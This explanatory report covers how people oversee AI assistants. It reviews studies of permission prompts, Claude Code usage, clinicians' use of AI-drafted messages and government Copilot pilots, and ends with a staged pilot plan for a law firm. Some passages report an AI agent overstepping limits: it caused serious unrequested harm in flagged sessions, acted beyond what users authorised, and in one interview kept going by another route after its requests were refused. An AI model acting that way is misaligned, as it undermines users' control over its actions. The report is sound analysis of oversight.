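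The researchers then compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its steps, somewhat more with a summary that included citations, and the most with a summary organised around the task's specification. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. An email assistant could mislead the lawyer in the same way by linking its answer to the January letter. The letter is genuine and says 28 March, so checking the link would seem to confirm the wrong date.

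For the final study, the team built a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it than with the old screen, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. These results are imprecise because there were so few participants, but a firm should be wary of judging a review screen by how quickly people use it or how much they like it.

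### Fewer prompts, standing rules and delays

Yan partly tested whether showing people fewer prompts helps them pay attention. For a second group of 44 people, a language model first reviewed the assistant's 18 actions. It allowed eight, all of them necessary, and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. But people in this group still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt.

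Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten therefore didn't visibly improve people's judgement. Fewer prompts might still help over a working week, since an 11-minute session may be too short to cause much fatigue. The result also shows a weakness in automated checks that pass doubtful actions to a person, because the outcome still depends on that person's decision, however good the check is at spotting such actions.

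Yan's third group, which had 35 people, wrote standing rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules reduced the average number of prompts to 10.9, but the group's rate of blocking unrequested actions was an adjusted 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who saw every prompt. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar among those assigned at random.

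The main reason was that people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. That rate is not strictly comparable with the other groups', because anyone who had chosen "never" saw no prompt for that type of action. Every action involving private data was unrequested, so choosing "never" for private data would have blocked all of them without stopping any useful work, but only ten of the 35 people did so.

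Participants felt equally in control under all three arrangements, even though the standing rules protected them least. This is a good argument for a law firm to have an administrator block certain actions in advance. For example, if trainees cannot send settlement offers, the firm does not have to rely on a tired trainee to make the right decision about one.

A forced delay before the "Send" button becomes active might make people read more, but none of these experiments imposed one. Dissanayake's participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This difference doesn't show that waiting helps, because fixing a defect also takes time. People could also spend a forced delay looking at their phones instead of reading.

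For actions that a user can reverse, Yan suggests a different kind of delay, in which the assistant starts a short countdown and goes ahead unless the user cancels. This would suit archiving a newsletter, but using it for client emails would repeat the mistake of the Electric Elves' time limit.

Planted errors may be more promising, because they could improve checking as well as measure it. In the coding experiment, people seemed to check more carefully just after a failure they could see. A firm could show the lawyer each planted mistake she misses as soon as she approves the draft. But the improvement in the experiment apparently disappeared after one correct task, so an occasional planted error might do little for the drafts in between. A trial on real email could test how often a firm would need to plant errors and whether busy reviewers would tolerate them.

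## How users' oversight and stated trust change with experience

The experiments on checking lasted minutes or hours, but a lawyer who uses an AI assistant for a year may review thousands of drafts. Records of everyday use can show what people do over that longer period. The most detailed records come from a coding assistant and from hospitals where staff send computer-drafted messages to patients, so they don't cover ordinary office email.

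### Coding users after hundreds of sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

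More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

Anthropic plausibly concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. Experienced users interrupt more often, but this is weak evidence that they supervise more closely. Users who approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing it. After turning off approval prompts, they can stop it only by interrupting, so they may interrupt more often while preventing fewer mistakes overall. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes the finding as experienced users granting more freedom without intervening much more often.

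People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to mistakes. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Monitoring an assistant and intervening when necessary works better for code than for email. A programmer can test code before releasing it, and a long task gives her time to notice that something is going wrong. But a lawyer's email assistant, if left unattended, can send a reply before the lawyer knows it has written one. Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort than checking code, which could make users slower to trust it.

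For the same study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by agents its customers had built, and had Claude rate groups of similar actions for autonomy and risk from 1 to 10. Agents that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Agents that watched email and alerted staff to urgent messages scored 7.5 and 1.7. Only 0.8% of all the actions seemed irreversible, and Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example. The evidence about messages is limited and the ratings are rough, but they suggest that some businesses already let agents handle routine messages with little supervision.

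### Learned trust, changed settings or departing users

Anthropic's experience figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, grouped by number of completed sessions. The study came out on 18 February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged at least five a day. The most experienced group therefore consists of very heavy users, while the least experienced includes people who tried Claude Code a few times and gave up. Anthropic does not say it followed the same people from one group to the other.

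Departures alone could produce the whole increase. Suppose 100 people sign up, and 20 of them always let Claude run without approval while the other 80 never do. If all 20 stay and 50 of the others leave, the share who skip approval rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Anthropic could test this by checking the first 50 sessions of the people who later reached 750. If they had skipped approval in 40% of those early sessions too, experience would explain none of the rise.

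Another explanation is the default setting, which Anthropic accepts as part of the answer. Every new user started with prompts on, so even people who wanted fewer from the beginning had to find out how to turn them off. The average would rise gradually even if each person changed the setting just once, at different times, although Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign that trust builds steadily.

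Heavy users of Claude Code skip approval more often, but the records don't show how much of the difference comes from trust. Some users probably did learn to trust it, since many must have seen it do good work. However, a user's 750th session usually took place months after her first, and the product had improved by then, so she may have been responding to a better assistant rather than to her own longer experience of it.

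Later records will be even harder to interpret. Auto mode became the default on individual and Team plans in August 2026, so a new user who never opens the settings skips manual approval from the first day, whether or not she trusts the assistant.

### Approved prompts, rejected plans and skipped checks

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of individual permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

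Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Refusals therefore fell from 7% to 3%, which could be a sign of growing approval fatigue, but neither article says that the two figures cover the same users. Anthropic also introduced auto mode in the meantime, so the people who still saw prompts in August may have been different kinds of users.

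A high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. If only one prompt in 100 should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. To distinguish that reviewer from someone who clicks without reading, a company needs to know which prompts were dangerous, as it does when it has planted an error in one.

The figure for plans suggests that people can still object when they have something worth reading. A plan explains a whole approach, while a prompt may show one cryptic command. But plans may also need changing more often, and people may reject one because they want the task done differently, not because they think the plan is dangerous. A law firm could try having the assistant state the basis for a message before drafting it: "I will tell the client 28 March, based on the January letter." The lawyer could then object to the source as well as the date, though she would still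 have to remember that a later order exists.

The 97% figure excludes actions that never produced a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses prompts. By June, 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some of these commands in advance, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

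If the bypassed sessions contained as many actions as the others, users refused only about 2% of the actions that would normally have needed approval. The approval rate in an email log can be misleading in the same way. If a partner approves 97% of the messages she sees, but the assistant sends another hundred under an "Always allow" rule, her approval rate doesn't cover those hundred, so a firm should count them separately.

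### Harm in manual and automatic sessions

Anthropic also compared how much harm Claude Code did with manual approval and in Auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. Claude did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto mode.

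These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose Claude does serious harm in six of 10,000 sessions in each mode. If the safety software flags 95 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Automatic mode would look much safer, although the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not say what share of each kind of session its software flagged.

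Users also chose the mode themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, so users who follow that advice do their most dangerous work in manual sessions. Harm could therefore be more common in manual sessions even if manual review doesn't cause it, just as patients in intensive care die more often than patients on other wards because they are sicker.

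To show that Auto mode reduces harm, Anthropic would have to assign users to the two modes at random and check a sample of all their sessions. It had a good opportunity when it changed the default in August, because it could have switched a randomly chosen half of its users a few weeks before the rest.

The earlier article is better evidence of what the check can do, although it covers an older version. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' work, the check blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones, which makes it less likely that it scored 89% in the August experiment by blocking almost everything. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user authorised. Anthropic wrote that the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. That includes a lawyer who reads each reply before it goes out, so comparing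 the check with the average coder's clicking has little bearing on whether she should stop reading them.

### What clinicians do with drafted messages

Hospitals have used AI to draft replies to patients since 2023, always with a clinician deciding what to send. This practice is close to the draft-only stage and provides the best available records on high-stakes messages.

In the first deployments, clinicians did not use most of the AI-generated drafts. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, they used 20% on average, though clinical pharmacists in primary care used 44%. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports that 323 clinicians and support staff used 38% between August 2023 and July 2024. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reports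 that 122 physicians with access to drafts at UC San Diego spent more time reading messages and no less time replying, and that they wrote longer replies.

These figures are averages, so they don't show how individual clinicians' habits changed. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that healthcare providers chose to start from the AI draft 19.4% of the time, over ten months and more than 55,000 patient messages. The rate rose modestly during the study as the team improved its instructions to the model. If better drafts caused the increase, providers were responding to quality, as well-calibrated users should.

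How often users start from a draft is also a poor measure of how much they rely on it. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital over 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians started from the AI draft in 58% of replies, but only 43% of those replies, or about a quarter of the total, kept more than a tenth of its text. Using the draft also saved almost no time. Replies that kept more than a tenth of it took a median of 153 seconds, compared with 157 for those started from a blank page.

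The most useful month-by-month record comes from a Berlin hospital. *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation* (Roller, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) covers 22,157 messages that software suggested for kidney-transplant patients there between May 2024 and March 2026. A telemedicine team with three main nurses could send each suggestion unchanged, edit it or discard it. The team sent 55% to 66% of the suggestions in the first months and about 90% by the end.

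The average conceals large differences between types of message:

| Suggested message | Number | Sent unchanged | Edited, then sent | Not sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | 4,949 | 90.4% | 7.5% | 2.2% |
| Reminder to submit missing measurements | 14,240 | 77.6% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Query about an abnormal reading | 2,968 | 16.3% | 4.1% | 79.6% |

The nurses clearly trusted the system more with some types of message than others. They nearly always sent its appointment reminders but discarded most of its messages about abnormal readings. The researchers read 20 edited examples of each type and found that edits to the reminders were mostly stylistic. In messages about abnormal readings, staff often added facts that the software lacked, such as an earlier phone call, and sometimes made the advice more urgent. This supports giving each type of message its own permission stage.

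All three nurses in Berlin used the system more during the first year, so departing users can't explain the early growth. Improved suggestions might explain some of it, since the hospital could update the wording in response to feedback. The system used approved templates and fixed rules rather than a language model to produce each message. A nurse can quickly learn what a template will say, so her growing reliance on one doesn't show that she would, or should, come to rely on messages written by a model.

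Roller and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign of growing familiarity and trust. But the logs record only what the nurses clicked, not whether they read the message or whether it was correct. A nurse who checked every reminder and one who checked none would leave identical records. Some reminders could also be out of date, because the software used a copy of the patient database made at 4 a.m. A patient who sent her blood pressure at 8 a.m. might get a reminder at 9 a.m. to send it. That mistake is a nuisance, but an assistant that misses a court order filed the same morning could cause a client to lose her case.

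The number of messages also grew, from fewer than 200 a month before the system was introduced to more than 1,000 afterwards. Part of the apparent reliance may therefore come from messages nobody would have written without the software. If a law firm's assistant starts sending follow-ups that no client asked for, its share of the firm's mail will rise even if the lawyers don't trust it with any more of their existing correspondence.

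### What people say about trust

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 people asked about permissions, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant one if they trusted the tool or its vendor, whether from experience or by reputation. But 58.9% said they would never grant an agent access to email or other personal information.

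Those figures correspond to 61 and 63 of the 107 people, so at least 17 must have given both answers. For them, trusting a tool was a reason to grant some permissions but not to give it access to their email. This fits Lee and See's view that people can trust one function more than another. A programmer may let an agent edit her code because she can test the result, but still refuse to show it her private correspondence.

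The survey also found that most people would not let an agent see email at all, even though 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only permissions than others. This suggests that people judge a permission by what the agent would read as well as by whether it can change anything. A firm that plans to connect an assistant to its mailboxes should expect some staff to object at the read-only stage.

These answers are about coding agents, which seldom need access to email. The same people might answer differently about an assistant they had chosen to manage their email. The question also combined email with other personal information, so it is unclear how many would refuse access to a work inbox alone. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, social media and online forums, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about AI agents.

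About a third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. This can be a reasonable response to good results, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably. Others were busy or tired. One interviewee said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster, and another said he read nothing at all when he had three hours to deliver something. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure rather than a settled preference. If a product uses a lawyer's past approvals to decide when to stop asking, it could therefore count approvals she gave while exhausted as evidence of what she wants.

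Experience can also make people more careful. One interviewee said that reading horror stories about agents had made them more cautious. While fixing a fault, the same person had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. It would make sense to supervise that agent more closely, even after many good sessions.

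People may also overestimate how well they understand their tools. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agent did, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described only partial understanding or none. Of those surveyed, 62.6% had also doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. A person can sincerely report trusting a tool, doubting it and fully understanding it, so a single question about trust reveals very little.

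A single survey cannot show how anyone's trust has changed. The 33.6% were remembering how careful they used to be, and people are poor judges of that. Asking the same people the same questions several times would give better evidence. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* did this for software that drafts notes of patient visits, surveying clinicians at Mass General Brigham before they started using it and again after 42 and 84 days. However, the repeated questions concerned burnout and professional fulfilment, not whether clinicians trusted the notes. The share with burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4% in the first comparison, which may be because the software is accurate or because clinicians stopped correcting its notes.

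Dropouts can still skew results when a study follows the same people. The 42-day comparison covered 265 clinicians, but the 84-day one covered only 192. If people who dislike a tool stop answering questions about it, average trust will appear to rise even when nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can check for this by comparing the early answers of those who stayed with those of people who left.

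### When greater reliance is justified

Neither use nor stated trust shows whether people trust an assistant the right amount. Two lawyers, for example, might each send 50 of every 100 drafts unedited in January and 90 in June. Over that time, the error rate of the first lawyer's assistant falls from 10% to 1%, while the second's stays at 10%. If neither lawyer is good at spotting faulty drafts, the first sends five of them unedited per 100 drafts in January and about one in June, while the second goes from five to nine. Their usage records are identical, and both might give the same answer to a survey about trust.

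Low use is just as ambiguous. Clinicians who ignored four-fifths of their drafts may have been avoiding bad ones or overlooking good ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) helps to distinguish these explanations by comparing the quality of used and unused drafts. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they did not. Clinicians seem to have preferred the better drafts, particularly by avoiding those with incomplete answers or information about the wrong patient.

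That is encouraging, but the drafts clinicians used still contained roughly one error for every four messages. Clinicians may have corrected some of these before sending. The checker also counted a lack of empathy as an error, so many of the errors may have been minor. A single comparison also doesn't show whether clinicians got better at choosing drafts as they gained experience.

One Anthropic record tracks both reliance and performance over time. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People who intervene less because an assistant has improved are adjusting their trust correctly. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic does not give the success rates. The rate could have doubled from 10% to 20%, which would justify very little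 change in supervision, or from 45% to 90%, which would justify much less supervision.

A run of good results can even make users' trust match a system's reliability less closely, as may have happened with the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions after ten correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that they used a simulated product, so the size of the effect may be different in practice.

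A firm can measure all of this with modest effort. Each month, a second lawyer could check 50 of the assistant's replies about deadlines against the case files, without knowing which ones the lawyer who uses the assistant had edited. That lawyer would write down beforehand how many of the 50 she expected to be wrong, and the mail system would show how many she had sent unedited. If she expects one error and the second lawyer finds five, she trusts the assistant too much with deadlines, even if she says in a survey that she is wary of it. One month's sample is too small to be sure, because five errors in 50 are compatible with a true error rate of about 3% to 22%. After six months, the firm would have 300 checked replies and could see whether her estimates had become more accurate.

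## How administrators run pilot groups, and what the trials measured

Administrators usually give a new tool or permission to a pilot group, a limited set of users, before the rest of the organisation, so that a bad setting doesn't affect every client at once. Microsoft recommends this for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. British government departments have published detailed reports on large Copilot pilots, which contain plenty about how much time people thought they saved but almost nothing about whether a wrong message reached anyone.

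### Setting up a pilot group

Microsoft's advice on whom to include in a pilot varies. In one guide, it suggests recruiting IT staff, administrative assistants, customer service staff and other frequent users of Office. Frequent users give quick feedback, but they may not resemble people who use the assistant only occasionally and in a hurry. In its playbook for business leaders, Microsoft advises giving licences to whole teams so that people can learn from each other. Whole teams are also useful for high-stakes email, because a colleague who knows the same case is more likely to notice a wrong date.

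Before anyone gets a licence, the administrator has to clean up file permissions. Copilot retrieves only what its user could already open, but that can include sensitive files that were shared too widely. For example, a partner may have shared a settlement folder with the whole firm years ago and forgotten about it. Even if no trainee has ever looked for the folder, Copilot can find it in seconds.

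Stout (2025), in *Episode 1*, a Microsoft guide for regulated industries, sets out the clean-up in phases:

- **Pilot, two to four days.** The administrator lists the 100 most visited sites on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, and looks for sensitive or widely shared files. Copilot goes to a few users, with access to up to 100 low-risk sites. Data-loss rules run in simulation, recording what they would have blocked without blocking it.
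- **Deployment, two to four weeks.** Site owners review who has access, and the administrator restricts critical sites and switches the rules on. If Copilot's search was limited to selected sites, the administrator then lifts that limit.
- **Operation, a month or more.** The administrator reviews permissions regularly, handles alerts and removes inactive sites.

This is a sensible order for protecting files, but a four-day pilot on low-risk sites tests very little of what would worry a law firm. Copilot gets wider access only after the pilot ends, and a wrong deadline can take weeks to be noticed. Microsoft marks the pilot phase as optional in its blueprint for this work. A firm should treat the day it lifts the search limit as the start of a new stage, and check shared mailboxes as carefully as shared folders.

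Administrators next assign licences. In its own rollout, Microsoft first assigned them to individuals and later tied them to groups, so adding someone to a group gave that person a licence and removing them took it away. A firm can attach permissions to groups in the same way if its product allows different settings for each group.

Microsoft then suggests a welcome email and a way to send feedback. It also recommends training, but in the British trade department's pilot, described below, official sessions made little difference to how satisfied people were with Copilot. People who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves were more satisfied, though people who like a tool may also choose to spend longer learning it. For email, the most useful training would probably be practice on faulty drafts, with the answers shown afterwards.

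Neither Microsoft's rollout guide nor its playbook names a result that should stop a pilot. The playbook tells managers to track active users on a dashboard and celebrate successes publicly. But the number of active users can rise even if the drafts are bad. If it falls because the drafts are wrong, a manager who has promised high adoption may order more training. The firm has to write its own stop conditions, preferably before anyone becomes attached to the tool.

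### Release rings

Release rings are groups, each larger than the last, that receive a change in turn. Each ring gets the change only after the previous one has used it without serious trouble. The practice comes from software updates. A company might install a new version on the IT department's computers, then on a few hundred others, then on all of them, so that a faulty version stops 20 people from working rather than 4,000.

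Microsoft released Copilot to its own staff in a similar way. Product engineers got access first, followed by some sales and marketing staff. The third group included support, human resources, legal and security staff, along with works councils, which represent employees. Microsoft then extended access to the whole company, more than 300,000 employees and outside staff. Most early support requests came from people asking when they would get access, so administrators can expect pressure to widen a ring early.

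Small pilot rings often miss uncommon faults. If a fault affects one user in 100, a ring of 20 people has only an 18% chance of including anyone who has it. A ring of 100 has a 63% chance, and a ring of 300 has a 95% chance. The first ring can catch faults that affect nearly everybody, such as access to a sending tool that the administrator meant to block, but it can't show that the assistant is safe in unusual cases.

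Rings work well for software updates because a crash is obvious and the administrator can often reinstall the old version. But an email with the wrong date looks normal, and reinstalling the old version does not unsend it. So the wait between rings should depend on how long people take to notice an email error. A week may be enough for appointment times, but replies about court deadlines need a much longer wait or someone to check them against the case files.

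### Three overlapping British trials

Governments have tested Copilot on a much larger scale than most firms could. The Australian Government's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* covers a 2024 trial that is now mainly of historical interest because the product has changed so much. The largest British trial, the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), gave licences to 20,000 people in 12 government organisations.

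Two of those organisations published their own evaluations, the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). The three reports partly describe the same people using the same product, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate trials would be.

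| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade | Department for Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Selection | Spread across departments in line with staff numbers | About 70% volunteers, 30% random | Volunteers and people nominated by colleagues |
| Dates | October to December 2024 | October to December 2024 | October 2024 to March 2025 |
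| Main data | 7,115 survey replies | 300 diaries | 1,716 survey replies |
| Comparison group | None | 6 non-users interviewed, 5 given test tasks | 2,535 non-users surveyed |
| Reported time saved | 26 minutes a day | 12 minutes per email-writing task | 19 minutes a day after adjustment |
| Quality check | Users' opinions | Blind marking of test tasks | Users' satisfaction with their own work |
| Change in use | Use in Outlook fell 10% from its peak | Weekly use averaged 64% of licence holders | Not tracked |

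None of the three trials measured trust before and after. The Department for Work and Pensions came closest by asking users, near the end, how interested they had been in getting a licence and how interested they were in keeping it. Half said they had been extremely interested at first, and 77% said they were extremely interested in an extension. These answers show that users liked having Copilot, but not that they trusted it more, since a lawyer might be just as keen to keep an assistant even if she always checks the dates it gives her.

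The interviews are more informative about trust. Pensions staff said they were more confident in Copilot when it summarised material they already knew, and more careful when it drew on the web or covered unfamiliar subjects. If they did what they described, their trust was well calibrated. In the trade department, some users said they might check output less thoroughly when they were not going to share it. That is reasonable for private notes, but a wrong date in a private summary can later end up in an email.

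### Minutes saved, by estimate and by stopwatch

The figure of 26 minutes a day comes from a question that had ranges of time as its answer options. The Government Digital Service took the middle of each range, counted the top range as 60 minutes and averaged the results. The trial did not time anyone's work and had no comparison group without Copilot. It collected usage records, but those show only whether people used the tool.

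Researchers at the trade department watched and timed a few staff doing short tasks with and without Copilot, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used it. Three people with Copilot took an average of 7 minutes 30 seconds to write an email to senior staff, and two people without it took 7 minutes 43 seconds. That 13-second saving was far smaller than the 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, that users had estimated in their diaries for each email-writing task.

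The Department for Business and Trade describes both as small savings and treats the observed tasks as broadly supporting the diaries. For email, the tasks support only the claim that Copilot did not make people slower. People may have used Copilot for harder emails in their own work than in the test, and five people are too few to settle the matter. Still, a firm that multiplied the diary figure by its number of emails could hugely overestimate the benefit. The department found no robust evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, though it had not set out to measure productivity in depth. The non-users it interviewed had noticed no improvement in their colleagues' output.

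The pensions department had a much better comparison group, but its main result is hard to interpret. It compared how much time users and non-users said they spent on eight routine tasks. The difference was 10 minutes a day before any adjustment, and stayed between 10 and 12 minutes when the researchers adjusted for grade, age, type of work and health. When they also adjusted for interest in AI, it rose to 19 minutes.

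The Department for Work and Pensions' explanation is that people who are keen on AI spend longer on these tasks when they don't have Copilot. This may be true, but the adjustment depends on users' descriptions of their original interest in AI, which they gave after months with the tool. The department acknowledges that using Copilot may have influenced those answers.

The 19 minutes is also an average across the eight tasks. The separate estimates range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching, with 25 for writing emails, and they add up to 155 minutes a day. It is far more likely that people are poor at estimating these times than that Copilot saved each user that much, since only 30% of users claimed to save more than an hour when asked directly.

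### Volunteers, respondents and novelty

Volunteers for a pilot tend to like the technology already. In the pensions department's trial, staff with and without Copilot licences held similar jobs but differed widely in their initial interest in the tool. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.48 between having a licence and initial interest, and 0.11 between having a licence and civil service grade.

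Choosing some users at random helps only if they also respond. In the trade department's trial, people chosen at random held about 30% of the licences but wrote only 18% of the 300 diaries analysed. Roughly 35% of volunteers returned a usable diary, compared with about 18% of those chosen at random. The department found no difference in satisfaction between the two groups, but randomly chosen people who ignored Copilot were probably the least likely to fill in a diary.

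The cross-government survey seems to have had the same problem. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, while usage records show that about 20% of licence holders were inactive over a typical 30 days. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap suggests that keen users were more likely to respond. If non-respondents saved no time, the average saving would fall from 26 minutes to about 9.

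A firm can avoid much of this by choosing at random which volunteers get the assistant first. If 80 people want it, the firm gives 40 of them access now and asks the other 40 to wait two months. Both groups are equally keen, so a difference between them is much more likely to come from the assistant. The result still applies only to people who wanted the assistant, and the firm would need a later test on everyone else.

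A novelty effect is harder to detect in these trials. Copilot use in Outlook fell from its peak, but the last month included Christmas. In the trade department, daily use peaked at 50% of licence holders on 8 October and averaged 30% on working days over the whole pilot. The peak may reflect who had Copilot at the time rather than enthusiasm that later faded, because the department was still handing out licences in October and had given the first ones to volunteers. Interviewees also said they tended to use Copilot more as the pilot went on.

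In a pilot of email permissions, novelty matters most in its effect on how carefully people check drafts. Someone who has just been warned about mistakes will probably read the first 20 drafts more closely than later ones. A firm should therefore plant errors in both the first and last weeks of the pilot and compare how many are caught in each period.

### Nobody counted wrong messages

No trial in the table counted wrong messages sent, and none compared draft-only access with permission to send. People used Copilot mainly to summarise and draft email. Microsoft introduced its Copilot agents partway through the cross-government trial, and the Government Digital Service left them out of its research. The pensions department published its report in 2026, but the data are from about a year before Microsoft previewed Cowork, which can send email.

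The trade department's blind marking is the closest thing to an error count. Emails written with Copilot scored 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy and those written without it scored 4.0, from the same five people. A good result on email does not necessarily apply to other tasks. On presentation slides, Copilot users scored 1.5 for accuracy and non-users scored 5.

The department also asked whether people had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact. In the diaries, 22% said yes, 43% said no, and the rest were unsure, had not used it or did not answer. These are shares of people, not messages, so someone who noticed one error counts the same as someone who noticed 50. The figures also leave out errors that people missed.

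In 51% of the diary entries about writing an email, users said that checking took less time with Copilot. The drafts may have had fewer errors than the users' own, or the users may have checked them less. Checking a sample of those emails for factual errors would have shown which, and is the most useful step a firm could add to the government's method.

The Department for Business and Trade also reports that legal and policy staff found Copilot less suitable, because their work depends on context and exact wording. It interviewed nobody in a role classed as legal, so this is weak evidence about lawyers.

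### More users or more rights

Administrators can widen a pilot by giving the assistant to more people or by letting it do more. Microsoft's guidance and the British trials are about adding people. If 40 people draft with an assistant for two months and nothing goes wrong, the firm has learned something about letting 400 people do the same, but very little about letting the assistant send messages itself, because a person decided whether to send each one.

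A pilot can also test the right permission with an unrepresentative group. Suppose ten careful secretaries let an assistant send appointment confirmations unattended, and every confirmation is correct. The trial tests the permission to send, but those secretaries may keep unusually tidy calendars. In a department where people note appointments on paper, the same assistant could repeatedly confirm the wrong times.

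With more users, the same error rate also does more harm. If 20 people each send ten AI-drafted replies a day and 1% are wrong, two clients a day get a bad reply, and one person can find those replies and phone the clients. With 400 people, 40 replies a day are wrong, and the firm needs a department to find them and phone the clients.

The firm should change either the users or the permissions at each step, but not both. If it changes both and errors rise, it can't tell whether the new permission is dangerous or the new users are careless.

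### When the supplier starts the pilot

A pilot needs a group that does not yet have the feature. Suppliers often remove that group by switching features on for everyone, as Microsoft did with its Cowork preview and Anthropic did with Auto mode. A firm that had not changed its settings could have ended up testing the feature on all its staff without planning to.

The product can also change during a pilot. The Government Digital Service reported that some departments struggled to keep up with new features and a renamed app during their three-month pilots. Results from October and December may therefore come from somewhat different tools.

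The best way to control new features during a pilot is to turn them off for the whole firm and then enable them for the pilot group. This works only if the supplier provides the off switch before it releases the feature. Every week, someone should also read the release notes and try to get the assistant to send a message to a test address from an ordinary account, because a setting that blocked sending last month may not cover a new tool. If the firm can't turn a feature off, it should record the date the feature arrived and analyse the weeks before and after separately.

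### An illustrative pilot for a 400-person firm

The following plan is an untested illustration for an imaginary law firm. The firm uses a product that lets it set permissions by group. The firm defines a serious error as a wrong date, amount, recipient or piece of advice that a client might act on.

| Stage | Users and rights | Length | Measure | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Preparation | Nobody has the assistant | 4 weeks | Test accounts search for 20 restricted files | Do not start while any account can find one |
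| 1. Reading | 80 volunteers, read-only | 4 weeks | 50 questions about old cases, with known answers; repeat the file search | Any restricted file appears, or more than two deadlines are wrong |
| 2. Drafting | 40 of the 80, chosen by lot, draft-only; the rest stay read-only | 8 weeks | 50 sent replies from each group checked every week | Three serious errors in a week's 50 drafting-group replies, or one confidential message to the wrong person |
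| 3. More users | 200 people in whole teams, draft-only | 8 weeks | The same weekly check on 50 replies; 100 planted wrong dates | As in stage 2, or reviewers miss more than half the planted dates |
| 4. Whole firm | All 400, draft-only | Ongoing | 50 sent replies checked every month | As in stage 2, counted by month |
| 5. Sending with approval | 20 existing users, for appointment confirmations from a template | 4 weeks | Every confirmation compared with the calendar | One wrong recipient or two wrong times |
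| 6. Unattended sending | The same 20 users and the same template | 8 weeks | The same comparison, on the day of sending | One wrong recipient or one wrong time |
| 7. More users | All 400, unattended confirmations only | Ongoing | The same comparison | As in stage 6, for the team affected |

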